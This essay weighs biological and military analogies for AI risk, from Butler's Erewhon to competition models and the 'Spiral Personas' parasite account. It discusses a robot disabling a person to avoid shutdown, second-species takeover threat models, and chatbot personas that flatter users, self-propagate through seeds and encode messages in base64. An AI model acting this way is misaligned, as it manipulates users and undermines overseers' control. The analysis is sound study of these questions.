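# Predator, parasite, invader or successor: biological and military analogies for AI risk

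## What the comparisons claim and how to test them

People often argue about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence by comparing it to something else. Some liken an AI system to a predator, or to a rival species that needs the same resources as humans. Others compare it to a disease, a parasite, an alien invader or an enemy army. Still others call AI humanity's child or heir, and a few of them think that humans should make way for it. Each of these analogies takes relations that hold in a familiar thing, the source, and applies them to a less familiar one, the target, which here is AI. The choice of source matters because it affects what people think should be done about AI. Comparing AI to an invader suggests that humans should mobilise against it, while comparing it to a child suggests that they should expect it to outlive them, and perhaps hope that it will, as parents usually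 do.

### Samuel Butler's machines

Most of these comparisons are older than the computer. Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, made several of them in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* on 13 June 1863. Butler applied the theory in Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) to machines. He wrote that machines descend from the lever much as animals descend from simpler animals, and that usefulness to humans determines which machines survive, as natural selection does for living things. Since machines improve far faster than animals do, Butler concluded that humans are making their own successors and will become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

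Butler was cheerful about this for most of the letter. He expected machines to treat people kindly because they would depend on people to feed, repair and reproduce them, just as people depend on livestock. He noticed that this reason would no longer hold if machines ever learned to reproduce unaided. Then he abruptly called for "war to the death" against every machine. His reason was that humans would lose first place, not that machines were hostile, since he had just described them as free of malice, greed and ambition.

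Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) expands the letter into three chapters, which purport to translate a treatise that persuaded an imaginary country to destroy its machinery. The treatise opens, in *The Book of the Machines*, with the lifeless early earth. Its writer argues that because consciousness arose there once, it may yet arise in machines. Later in the chapter he adds that he fears no existing machine, only how fast machines are changing. In the next chapter, *The Machines—Continued*, he suggests that man himself may become a parasite on the machines, an "affectionate machine-tickling aphid". A few paragraphs later he reverses the roles, and the machines prey on man through competition between people. Those who build better machines prosper and those who neglect them fall behind, so humans carry on the machines' struggle for existence for them.

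The last of the three chapters, *The Machines—Concluded*, considers people who would accept all this. They expect a gradual and comfortable bondage, with no clash of desires that could lead to a fight, and they ask why anyone should envy such benefactors. The treatise's writer answers only that the thought of his race being surpassed fills him with horror. An opponent then replies with a different analogy, that machines are detachable limbs and a spade is a longer forearm. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a historical account of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, describes an 1865 newspaper article in which Butler had already argued this side. Butler thus applied the same theory of evolution to the same steam engines and produced two comparisons that lead to opposite advice. Destroying machines is self-defence if they are a rival race, but it injures us if they are part of our bodies.

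Butler may not have meant any of this seriously. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called the theory that machines would supplant humanity "obviously absurd" and said he had developed it to show how easy it is to be plausible. In his preface to the second edition, a month later, he presented the machine chapters as an example of the "specious misuse of analogy". He told Darwin that his real target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), which reasons from the course of nature to religious truth. A bad argument can still have a true conclusion, however, and Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, referred to *Erewhon* in a lecture of about 1951, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, when he said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

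### How an analogy works

In her influential account of analogy, *Structure‐Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposes that people think of a situation as objects, their attributes and the relations between them. To understand an analogy, people match objects in the source (which she calls the "base") with objects in the target that play the same roles, then carry over the relations but not the attributes.

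An argument from *Erewhon* illustrates how an analogy can map relations. Critics of the treatise object that machines cannot reproduce, because people have to build them. Its writer replies that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The clover corresponds to the machine and the bee to the human builder. The analogy ignores attributes such as petals and wings. It carries over the relation "reproduces only with the help of", together with its cause. The bee visits the clover because it gains food, and people build machines because they gain by it. Gentner held that people prefer this kind of mapping, in which causes tie several relations together, to a handful of separate likenesses, and she called this preference systematicity. A robot built with fangs would share an attribute with a predator, but a match of attributes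 alone hardly counts as an analogy. Gentner and Kurtz (2006) class it as a mere-appearance match.

Gentner's encyclopedia entry *Analogy* (2025) reports general agreement that people map analogies in roughly this way. But the theory only describes how people interpret comparisons. An analogy can be satisfying because its parts fit together closely and still have a false conclusion, which was the point of Butler's joke.

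In the 1960s, the British philosopher of science Mary Hesse offered a way to sort what an analogy has established from what it has not. The positive analogy covers features that source and target are known to share, the negative analogy covers those in which they are known to differ, and the neutral analogy covers those that nobody yet knows whether they share. The steam engine of 1872 and an animal both burn fuel with the help of air, which belongs to the positive analogy. No two engines ever produced a young one, as the treatise admits, and that belongs to the negative analogy. Whether machines might one day be conscious was unknown, so it belonged to the neutral analogy. Hesse thought the neutral part was where an analogy could help a scientist, because it suggests what to look for. Most of the argument about AI also concerns this part, where a confident speaker can most easily present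 a guess as a finding.

Much depends on what a speaker uses the analogy for. In 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray explained natural selection by describing how boat-builders vary their boats and keep the better ones; *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes the passage. Gray was illustrating a theory that Darwin had argued for on other grounds, and he acknowledged that boats do not reproduce by writing "if boats could engender". The economist Alfred Marshall was more ambitious. In a paper of about 1867, he imagined a machine that makes others like itself, with small accidental variations, and reasoned that the variants best at finding fuel would run longest, so natural selection would occur. This is a hypothesis with stated conditions, and anyone can check whether a real machine meets them.

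The treatise in *Erewhon* uses analogy as proof. Its writer concedes that the parallel between machines and living things is incomplete and will probably remain so, but still infers from it a duty to act at once. That inference needs a reason to think that the matching features are the ones that produce the danger. Once someone supplies that reason, it supports the conclusion without the analogy.

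### A test in three questions

Three questions follow from this, and they apply to any claim that AI is like some dangerous thing:

1. What mechanism makes the source dangerous?
2. Does AI have that mechanism?
3. What can one predict from the comparison that one could not predict from a plain description of AI?

A case from outside AI shows how they work. Early debates about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, drew heavily on a comparison with asbestos. Matthijs Maas recounts this in *AI is Like…* (2023), a review for the Institute for Law & AI. Asbestos fibres are thin enough to travel deep into the lung, too long for the scavenger cells there to swallow, and durable enough to stay for decades. They cause lasting inflammation, which can lead to cancer. The danger comes from that combination of shape and durability, and has nothing to do with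 industry once having thought asbestos a wonder material.

The answer to the second question depends on the material, because nanotechnology covers many. Some carbon nanotubes are long, stiff and durable like asbestos fibres, unlike the roundish particles in some sunscreens, which might still do harm in another way. If the comparison with asbestos holds, long nanotubes should inflame the lining of the lung more than short ones of the same chemical make-up. Someone who knew only that nanotubes are very small pieces of carbon would have no reason to expect this, and toxicologists can test it in animals. The analogy is therefore useful for one class of material, but it doesn't support a ban on nanotechnology as a whole.

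A comparison that fails the test shows only that any danger from AI has to come from somewhere else, not that AI is safe. A comparison may also pass the second question and still fail the third, because it adds nothing to the plain description. It may be a good way to explain a worry to a newcomer, but it is not additional evidence for the worry. The writer Matthew Barnett objects to most AI risk analogies for much the same reason.

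### Agents, alignment, convergence and moral status

The second question asks about properties of AI systems, and four terms for such properties recur throughout the debate.

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Wolves and generals are agents, but viruses are not. The predator and invader comparisons therefore make sense only if AI systems are agents, while the disease comparison just requires something that copies itself and spreads. AI systems vary widely in how well they fit the definition of an agent. A program that labels photographs barely fits it, while one that works through a long project with software tools, deciding at each stage what to do next, fits much better. The boundary is vague, and Butler plays with it in his treatise by counting the governor of a steam engine, a device that regulates the engine's own power, among the signs of a new form of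 life.

An AI system is *aligned* if its goals and conduct fit what its makers or humanity intend. Those intentions can conflict, since a company or a government may intend things that most people would reject. A system can also be misaligned without bearing anyone ill will, as when it pursues a badly specified goal with great competence. The treatise in *Erewhon* touches on the problem when it considers whether human moral influence could keep machines in order. Its writer doubts that it will ever be safe to put much trust in a machine's moral sense.

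*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to want the same means, such as survival and resources. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an argument of this kind in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named the thesis. An agent that makes plans to reach almost any goal will usually do better if it keeps running, if nobody changes its goal, and if it has more money, energy or computing power. An agent that plans well enough to notice this has a reason to secure these things, even if it doesn't value them for their own sake. How strongly this tendency appears in the systems people actually build is an empirical question.

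*The Book of the Machines* describes a potato in a dark cellar that sends its shoots along the floor towards the light and exploits its neighbours where it can. Evolution favoured potatoes that grabbed resources, so the potato does this without planning. An AI system could in principle come to seek resources through its own planning or through a process that selects the systems that spread best, and evidence against one route is not evidence against the other.

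A being has *moral status* if it matters morally for its own sake, so that people owe it something regardless of its use to them. The term is most important in the argument over AI as humanity's heir. Butler's successors enjoy perpetual calm, and he took for granted that they could experience it. George Eliot's narrator in *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879) instead imagines, as *Babbage Meets Darwin* relates, a planet of machines that carry out operations as intricate as human speech without being conscious. If consciousness is necessary for moral status, nobody left on such a planet would have it, however intelligent the machines were.

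### The comparisons in policymaking

Biological and military analogies make up only a small part of what people say about AI. Maas collected 55 comparisons, from "stochastic parrot" to "the new electricity", and sorted them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for, or what side-effects it has. The ones closest to the comparisons at issue here are these:

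| Comparison | What it concerns | What it brings to policymakers' attention |
|---|---|---|
| Organism | What AI is | How machine behaviour develops and evolves |
| Alien | What AI is | Inhumanity, incomprehensibility, deception |
| Evolutionary process | How AI works | Unpredictable results and perverse solutions |
| Animal | How people relate to AI | Protection from abuse; who is liable for harm |
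| Our creation ("mind children") | How people relate to AI | Parental duties; humanity as a good or bad example |
| Next evolutionary stage or successor | How people relate to AI | The long run of history; posthumanist ethics |
| Weapon | What people use AI for | The laws of war, proliferation, terrorism |

Maas's table includes the successor but not the predator, the parasite, the pathogen or the invader, and its closest entries are different comparisons. Its animal is more like a ward or a farm animal than a wolf. A weapon is something someone uses, whereas people who compare AI to an enemy army mean that the AI itself is the enemy.

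Maas argues that analogies act at five stages of policymaking, starting well before any law exists. They influence which technologies people develop. In the early 1950s, Soviet ideologists rejected the likeness between man and machine, and Soviet research turned away from thinking machines for decades. Analogies also affect which disciplines study a technology's effects. They help decide which problems reach the political agenda. Vivid accounts of injury helped campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines, but did less for the campaign against "killer robots". Within the policy process, analogies make some remedies look more natural than others. Experiments on metaphors for crime have also found this effect, though it was modest. Finally, courts and legislatures routinely reason by analogy. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals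 used in war, and each comparison has different consequences under international humanitarian law.

These comparisons are all examples of what scholars call framing, which means describing a matter in terms that make some of its features, and some responses to it, more noticeable than others. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, gives the example of describing AI development as a "race", which draws attention to speed and away from safety. Likewise, a general and an epidemiologist would notice different things about the same AI system, and a government that thinks of AI as an invader will probably consult military experts before epidemiologists.

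Maas holds that an analogy cannot, in some sense, be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems right for illustrations, but an analogy offered as proof can be wrong because its conclusion can be false. Maas also warns that analogies may lead people to attribute to a technology characteristics it does not have. It is hard to say how much comparisons with predators, parasites and invaders have helped or harmed policy. *Metaphors for AI*, an overview on the blog Making Science Public, lists studies that found animal and war metaphors in media coverage of AI, but no academic analysis focused on metaphors in the AI safety debate.

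## AI as a predator or a rival species

People who compare advanced AI to a predator or a rival species usually warn that humans, long the most capable beings on Earth, may soon share it with something more capable. But predators and rivals do harm in different ways. A wolf eats deer and needs them to keep breeding, whereas a sheep competes with deer for grass and would do better without them. People often shift from one analogy to the other when they discuss AI, but the difference affects how likely the danger is and what people could do about it.

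### The gorilla, the second species and the tiger cub

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines far more intelligent than themselves. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the lineage that became human. Gorillas fared badly as a result, and their survival now depends on what humans decide.

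Humans control the fate of gorillas because humans are more intelligent. They are not stronger, and few of them wish gorillas any harm. AI companies are trying to build machines that are more intelligent than humans. By this comparison, the machines will control the fate of humans unless the two cases differ in some way that matters.

The two cases differ in at least one way, which Russell emphasizes. No ape planned the human lineage or could test it first, whereas people choose which machines to build. His comparison alone would only be a reason to stop building them, so he looks for a mechanism. He finds it in what he calls the King Midas problem, in which a machine does great harm by competently pursuing an objective that its makers stated badly. Much of the rest of the book is about how to build machines without this fault.

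"More intelligent" also needs some unpacking. One unarmed person in a forest is no match for a gorilla, and for most of human history people probably posed little threat to the species. They became dangerous once they had farms, guns and large societies that passed on what they learned. The AI researcher Richard Ngo allows for this in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), where he describes intelligence as what lets humans run complex societies and use advanced technology. His "second species argument" has four premises:

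1. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with ours, so that they want outcomes we would not.
4. Building such systems would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

Humanity would then be only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo put the word in quotation marks and called the argument plausible but not proven. He thought AI systems could pull ahead because people can copy them, the copies can share what they learn, and the systems can help design better ones. He was less sure that they would have large-scale goals, since a system might answer questions brilliantly without trying to change the wider world. People also have means of defence that gorillas never had. Ngo thought control would depend heavily on how fast AI develops, how well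 people can see what goes on inside the systems, how tightly they restrict their use, and how well companies and governments coordinate.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, compared humanity in an April 2025 CBS interview to the owner of a very cute tiger cub, who ought to worry unless he can be sure it won't want to kill him when it grows up. Hinton has put the chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades at 10 to 20 per cent, an estimate that Gray (2026) repeats in *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*. A cub behaves well partly because it is too weak to do otherwise, so its good behaviour reveals little about how it will act as an adult, and the same could be true of an AI system. But the owner also knows what grown tigers do because there are plenty of them, while nobody has yet met a superintelligent AI.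 The analogy therefore justifies caution but doesn't support any particular probability of extinction.

Josh Engels, who left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, told the BBC that it is better, in a sense, to see AI as a second species that people are practically giving birth to than as a technology. Vera Lavrentyeva (2026) reported the remark in *AI may become a new species that humans cannot control*, for the Russian news site Vesti. Engels wrote in September 2026 that there was a "terrifying chance" of immense harm from AI within five years, as The Indian Express reported in *‘We need more time’* (2026). He said he did not know the exact probability, and he wanted slower development so that AI's capabilities would not outrun the ability to align it.

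These comparisons don't specify how the second species would do harm. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, was more specific a few days after Engels. He had once offered "a new digital species" as a metaphor in a TED talk, which Microsoft AI's *What is AI anyway?* presents as a compelling vision of the future. Now he used similar words to warn that AI could become a "new silicon species" if companies give it its own objectives and resources, as Eastern Eye reported in *AI Could Become a ‘New Silicon Species’, Says Mustafa Suleyman* (2026). He told the BBC that such systems could compete with humans for resources regardless of any affection they had for humanity, according to El Observador's *Microsoft advierte que la IA sin control podría dar lugar a una “especie no humana”* (2026). He was describing a competitor, whereas a tiger that kills its owner at least behaves like a predator.

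### Why predators need their prey

Ecologists describe the two relations with different equations. Alfred Lotka in the United States and Vito Volterra in Italy worked out both sets independently in the 1920s. If N is the number of prey and P the number of predators, the predator-prey equations are:

dN/dt = rN − aNP

dP/dt = baNP − mP

Here dN/dt and dP/dt are the rates at which the two populations change. Without predators, prey multiply at rate r. Predators and prey meet in proportion to the product of their numbers, and the constant a measures how often a meeting ends in a kill. Each kill adds b new predators on average, and predators die at rate m.

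In the second equation, predators depend on their prey and increase only when baN is larger than m, which means when there are more than m/(ba) prey. If a is 0.01, b is 0.1 and m is 0.5 a year, the threshold is 500 prey. With 1,000 prey the predators grow at a rate of 0.5 a year, with 250 they shrink at a rate of 0.25 a year, and with none their number halves about every 17 months. Once predators are scarce enough, the prey recover and the cycle repeats. Neither population dies out in the model, although in nature a small population can easily die out by chance.

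The equations above describe a specialist predator, and this protection disappears if the predator has something else to eat. The brown tree snake, a generalist, reached Guam around the end of the Second World War and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. It could keep hunting the last birds because it also ate lizards and rodents, which stayed plentiful.

An AI that depended on people for electricity, chips and repairs, as Butler's machines did, would have the same reason for restraint as a specialist predator. An AI that could run its own power stations and chip factories would not.

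Dependence isn't always reassuring either, because a powerful species can keep the one it depends on numerous without giving it a good life. People raise chickens for food, so more than 20 billion are alive at any time, many of them in cages.

### How a competitor wins without attacking

The competition equations have no term for killing. Each species has a carrying capacity, K, which is the number that its environment can support when the other species is absent. A competition coefficient, α, measures how much room one member of the other species takes up, compared with one more member of its own:

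dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × [1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁]

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × [1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂]

Suppose that the environment can support 100 of species 1 or 200 of species 2. Each member of species 2 takes up as much of species 1's room as another member of species 1 would, so α₁₂ is 1. Each member of species 1 takes up only half as much of species 2's room as another member of species 2, so α₂₁ is 0.5. Now put two members of species 2 into an environment that species 1 already fills. The bracket in each equation multiplies that species' maximum growth rate, and a negative value means that the population shrinks:

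| Number of species 1 | Number of species 2 | Bracket for species 1 | Bracket for species 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | −0.02 | 0.74 |
| 60 | 80 | −0.40 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 180 | −0.90 | 0.075 |
| 0 | 200 | – | 0 |

Species 1 declines once the two populations total more than 100, because its deaths then outnumber its births. Species 2 keeps growing and ends at 200, and species 1 ends at zero, although neither species attacks the other. The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause saw this happen in the 1930s when he grew two species of the single-celled *Paramecium* on the same food. *P. aurelia* regularly displaced *P. caudatum*.

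If each member of species 2 takes up only 0.4 of a place instead of a whole one, species 1 survives at 25 and species 2 settles at 187.5. In general, two competitors coexist when each limits its own growth more than the other's, usually because they need somewhat different things. Species 1 still loses three quarters of its population. Mountain gorillas are in a similar position. The 2018 count found a little over 1,000 of them, and even that number took determined protection by humans.

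The coefficients can also be negative, in which case each species helps the other grow. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) makes a biological comparison of this kind. It is arguably the best of the three descriptions at present, since people build the data centres and many of them benefit from the AI systems inside. The rival-species argument is about what happens if AI stops needing people.

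### What carrying capacity could mean for humans and AI

For people, the carrying capacity of a piece of land is roughly the number it can feed. For AI, it would be the number of systems the land can power. A hectare of wheat with an average yield produces food energy at a rate of about 1.6 kilowatts, enough for some 16 people. A hectare of solar panels in a sunny place might supply 50 kilowatts or more, enough to run and cool about 50 data-centre processors. These figures are rough, and nobody knows how many processors should count as one member of the species, but they show how an AI population could get more out of a hectare than a human population could, as species 2 does in the example.

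The competition would be weaker than the example assumes if the two populations used different land. Solar panels work well in deserts, where wheat does not grow, so an expanding AI population could leave farmland alone for a long time. It would have less reason to leave farmland alone once the deserts were full or if it wanted the rivers for cooling.

Another possible meaning is income, which could become important much sooner. Most people live by selling their work. If an AI can do the same work for the price of some electricity, employers have little reason to pay a person more than that, while the AI's owners may bid up the price of land and energy. Something like this happened to American horses and mules, whose numbers fell from around 25 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960. Tractors and lorries did their work more cheaply, so farmers, without any hostility towards the animals,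 stopped breeding them and used the pasture for something else. Unlike horses and mules, though, many people own property and can vote. Economists disagree about whether trade would leave people with enough to live on.

The model leaves out most of what people could do to change the outcome. Its coefficients are fixed, but a government can change how much AI competes with people, for instance by limiting data centres' electricity use or by taxing their owners and paying everyone an income. Populations in the model grow by breeding, whereas companies decide how many AI systems to run, at least for now. The carrying capacities are fixed too, but technology has raised the human one many times over. The equations also do not include differences within each species, or alliances, property and plans. They show that one species can exclude another without hostility, but not how likely this is to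 happen to humans.

### Why losing habitat is the better comparison

Competition also fits the way humans endanger other species, at least on land. The 2019 global assessment by IPBES, the intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity, found that the largest single cause of damage to nature on land is the conversion of habitat, mostly into farms. In the sea, the largest cause is fishing, which is closer to predation.

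Hunting usually gets harder as an animal becomes rare, because each kill takes longer, and most hunters then turn to something else. Clearing land does not get harder as species disappear. A field of soya earns its owner the same whether or not clearing it killed the last frog of some species, and he may never learn that the frog existed. Clearing also affects every species in a place at once, while a hunter usually wants only a few. Ecologists estimate the losses with a rule of thumb, S = cAᶻ, where S is the number of species that an area A can support, c is a constant for the region, and z is often around 0.25. With z at 0.25, clearing 90 per cent of a forest eventually reduces the number of species it can support by about 44 per cent.

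Past extinctions have had more varied causes. Hunters killed off Steller's sea cow and the great auk, and could do so because, like the snake on Guam, they had other things to eat. Invasive species, such as the rats and cats that people brought to islands, played a part in 60 per cent of recorded extinctions, according to a 2023 IPBES report, so it is wrong to attribute nearly all of them to habitat loss. But the rats are another example of the same point about motives, since the sailors who carried them had no hostility towards the birds.

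Gorillas are an awkward example because poachers and the Ebola virus, as well as the loss of forest, have killed a great many of them. Gorillas could not prevent any of these, so Russell's argument doesn't depend on the cause. But the frog is a better illustration of how an AI might harm people without hating them.

### Which features carry over

People fear a predator's hunger, hunting and dominance, but none of these obviously applies to AI. A tiger needs meat, but an AI system runs on electricity and gains nothing from a human body that it could not get more easily elsewhere. Evolution gave tigers claws and instincts for hunting particular animals. Developers could build an AI weapon to hunt people, but the danger would then start with whoever ordered it. Dominance does not fit even predators well, since tigers do not seek rank over deer. Animals compete for rank mainly with members of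 their own species, so the fear of an AI that wants to rule us owes more to chimpanzees and human kings than to predators.

Two features of the rival species, superior capability and indifference, may well carry over to AI. Developers are openly trying to achieve superior capability. For Gray, the nightmare is a superintelligence that rules or destroys the planet while being "indifferent to the species that invented it". Indifference is a weaker assumption than hatred, because it requires only that nobody succeeded in making the machine care. But a chess program can be very capable and wholly indifferent without threatening anyone. To be a threat, a system must also have goals that require resources people need, and be free to pursue them.

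The two comparisons also predict different things. If AI were like a specialist predator, people would be fairly safe as long as it depended on them, and the danger would come as attacks. If it is like a competitor, the first signs would be economic, such as higher electricity and land prices or falling wages, and they could appear while every AI system was still polite and obedient. The power use of data centres might be enough reason to expect higher electricity prices, but the competition model adds the conditions under which people would end up with a smaller share of resources or none.

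### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

Many AI researchers and psychologists think that all these comparisons rest on a mistake about intelligence. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued this in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay in *Scientific American*. Humans descend from social and often violent primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals gain rank, and rank helped them leave offspring. People therefore associate intelligence with wanting power. But Zador and LeCun hold that intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. It is a means of reaching goals that have to come from somewhere else. AI did not evolve by fighting for mates and territory, so they see no reason for it to want to take over unless someone builds in that desire. LeCun has also pointed to orangutans, which are very clever but mostly solitary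 and, in his view, have no drive to dominate one another.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the same objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), where he accuses the pessimists of confusing intelligence with motivation. He considers it an accident that the most intelligent species we know evolved through competition. He adds that even among humans the urge to conquer is far from universal, and offers women as his example.

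This is a good objection to the tiger cub analogy. A cub grows up dangerous because its ancestors lived by killing, and no AI system has ancestors like that, although language models learn from text that records a great deal of human ambition and may inherit some of it. The objection is much weaker against the rival species analogy, because the competition equations have no term for a wish to dominate and apply even to *Paramecium*, which has no wishes.

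The usual reply is instrumental convergence. Russell gave an example in an online exchange with LeCun about the essay. A robot values only fetching coffee, and a person might switch it off on the way. Fetching the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and the chance that the person switches it off is p. If the robot leaves the person alone, it can expect 1 − p. If it first disables the person, which reduces the value by c, it can expect 1 − c. The robot therefore does better by disabling the person whenever p is larger than c, and if c is zero, any chance of being switched off is enough. This requires no survival instinct or interest in power, only that the robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is off.

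LeCun replied that only a very foolish engineer would build such a robot without safeguards in its objective. In the example, that means making c so large that harming a person is never worth it. This would work if engineers could list every kind of harm in advance. Russell worries that they will leave something out, which he calls the King Midas problem, and that a more capable machine will be better at finding what they left out. LeCun expects people to correct such faults as they go along, as they do with other machines, but Russell doubts they will always get the chance.

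Pinker and the pessimists agree that intelligence does not determine goals. The pessimists rely on this point, because it means that a very intelligent machine need not share human values. The two sides disagree about whether real AI systems will plan towards goals as single-mindedly as the coffee robot does. Experiments on AI systems could help answer that question, but the answer also depends on which systems competition selects. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition between developers will favour selfish systems even if nobody wants them.

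Suleyman accepts the objection but still gives the warning. According to El Observador, he wrote in an essay published the same week as his BBC interview that AIs have no innate preferences or motivations, which is close to what LeCun and Zador had said. He fears that companies will give AIs such motivations by building systems that set their own goals, earn money and own property. He accuses Anthropic, a rival AI company, of moving in that direction by training its model, Claude, as if it were human. If he is right about the source of the danger, the rival species does not exist yet, and companies can still decide not to create it.

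## AI as a pathogen or parasite

Unlike a rival species, a parasite depends on its host. It lives off the host, harms it and spreads to others without needing intelligence or plans. Comparing AI to a parasite or germ therefore avoids the dispute over whether intelligent machines would want to dominate anyone. Butler described humans as the parasites, like aphids living on the machines, but writers today usually give AI that role.

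Writers compare different things to pathogens or parasites. Some mean software that copies itself from one computer to another. Others mean a hazard that developers should contain, as laboratories contain dangerous microbes. Since 2025, a few writers have also applied the comparison to patterns of text that spread through people and their chatbots, and theirs is the most detailed version.

### Software that copies itself

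Fred Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1984) defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by altering them to include a possibly evolved copy of itself. Cohen had tested one in 1983, with permission, on a university computer. In each of five trials, it gained full control of the system in under an hour.

The name "virus" fits because the mechanism is similar. A biological virus can reproduce only by using the machinery of a cell. Cohen's virus did nothing until somebody ran an infected program, and then it used that person's access rights to alter other programs. The comparison also led to useful predictions. In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM adapted epidemiologists' equations to computer viruses and found that even imperfect defences can prevent an epidemic, as long as the infection rate stays below a threshold.

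Biological and computer viruses change in different ways. Influenza changes because cells copy it with errors, and some of the errors help it spread. A random error in a computer program usually just breaks it, so people have to write most new computer viruses. This difference would shrink if an AI system could rewrite its own code as it spread, or copy itself to other machines without help. Experiments can test how well current systems do these things.

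### AI as something to contain

Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels, which range from an open bench for harmless bacteria to sealed suits for Ebola. In 2023 Anthropic modelled its *Responsible Scaling Policy* loosely on this scheme, with "AI Safety Levels" that require stricter precautions as models become more dangerous. The comparison holds for any AI system that could do great harm if it escaped or if the wrong people got hold of it, even one that doesn't copy itself or live off a host.

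David Manheim (2024), in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, argues that biological and AI risks differ too much for the comparison to be a good guide. His first reason is that they differ in attack surface, the places where an attack could get in. A pathogen attacks bodies, which change little, have evolved defences and are studied extensively. AI could also do harm through computer systems, politics, the courts, infrastructure and the economy, few of which evolved or were built to withstand attack.

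Manheim's other reasons are that people have done more to manage biological risks than the risks of AI. Health authorities have partly effective measures against pandemics, a treaty bans biological weapons, and decades of work have made laboratory accidents rarer. He guessed that at most a few thousand people were managing the risks of AI, on a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Doctors and laboratories know which diseases they must report and to whom, whereas AI developers had no agreed list of incidents to report and nobody to report them to.

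Some of these differences have narrowed since. California, for example, has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office since January 2026. A lack of standards for AI could also just as well be a reason to copy the ones that work in biology. The larger attack surface is a more lasting difference, but it makes AI look harder to contain than a pathogen. So does AI's agency, since an AI could persuade a technician to release it and a microbe cannot.

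One reader objected that differences can count only against a particular conclusion drawn from an analogy, not against the analogy in general. Manheim partly agreed. He accepts the claim that COVID-19 showed the need to act early against anything that grows exponentially. But he strongly opposes the general claim that governments should regulate AI as they regulate pathogens, because it ignores everything specific to either. This seems right, and it leaves the analogy with biosafety levels reasonably sound. The rule that precautions should increase with danger can apply to AI too, because it does not depend on how the danger works. The precautions themselves have to be based on knowledge of AI.

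### Adele Lopez's Spiral Personas

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, popularized the comparison of AI to a parasite. Adele Lopez, an independent AI safety researcher, wanted to know what chatbots were doing with users who had become psychotic after long conversations with them. She read hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She did this without AI assistance in case it distorted the results.

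She found some cases of psychosis, but many more people posting on behalf of a "persona", a character their chatbot had taken on. The personas claimed to be self-aware and often wrote about spirals and recursion, so she called them Spiral Personas. They encouraged their users to do things such as "awaken" more such personas in other people's chatbots.

Lopez describes a typical case month by month through 2025. In April, users of GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, began to report that their chatbot had awakened. Some had pasted in a "seed", a short prompt meant to bring out a persona. Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer GPT-5, and about half worked. In May, the typical user introduced the persona on Reddit, usually with a long manifesto written by the chatbot. The two now called themselves a "dyad", and the account's earlier interests disappeared from its posts.

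In June the dyads began spreading seeds and making "spores", files that record a persona so that someone can restore it or move it to another company's model. They also founded online communities and campaigned for AI rights. Many published treatises on consciousness with the stated aim of getting them into future models' training data. By July, chatbots were writing nearly everything some accounts posted. Pairs of users relayed messages between their chatbots, sometimes as rows of emoji or in base64, an encoding that people cannot read at sight.

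Activity declined in August, after OpenAI retired GPT-4o on the 7th, though users successfully campaigned for its return within days. Other users had already stopped, most often because the chatbot told them a blatant lie.

Lopez warns that the phases vary in length and order, and that many cases never reached all of them. In *Parasitic AI*, her March 2026 update for the nonprofit CivAI, she says that about 30 per cent of cases led to a project. The cause of the boom is also unclear. Lopez dates it to the start of April and therefore suspects an update to GPT-4o on 27 March. SMARTmania's *AI chatboti si vymysleli vlastní víru. Misionáře si našli mezi lidmi*, a Czech account based on a feature in *The Verge*, dates it to shortly after the notoriously flattering update of late April.

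### What counts as parasitic

Lopez compares the relationship between a user and a Spiral Persona to symbiosis, in which two organisms live closely together, and calls it parasitism only when it harms the user. She also distinguishes parasitism from ordinary sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. Feeding a user's false beliefs is sycophancy, and it becomes parasitism when it also tends to produce more personas, whether or not anyone intends this.

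By this standard, she judged most cases parasitic, mainly because the personas reinforced false beliefs. She judged others benign. The effects ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one. She thinks the most likely explanation, of those she considers, is that the parasitism emerged without design, through personas that were not themselves malicious.

Lopez's sample can show that such cases exist, but not how common they are. She found these people through their public posts, which are also how a persona spreads. She would have missed anyone who lost interest after a week or kept the persona private, so her sample will make personas look more contagious than they are. She lists heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness, brain injury and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but without a comparison group it is hard to know how much these people differ from others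 in the same forums. Lopez alone judged which cases were harmful, often from posts the chatbot had written.

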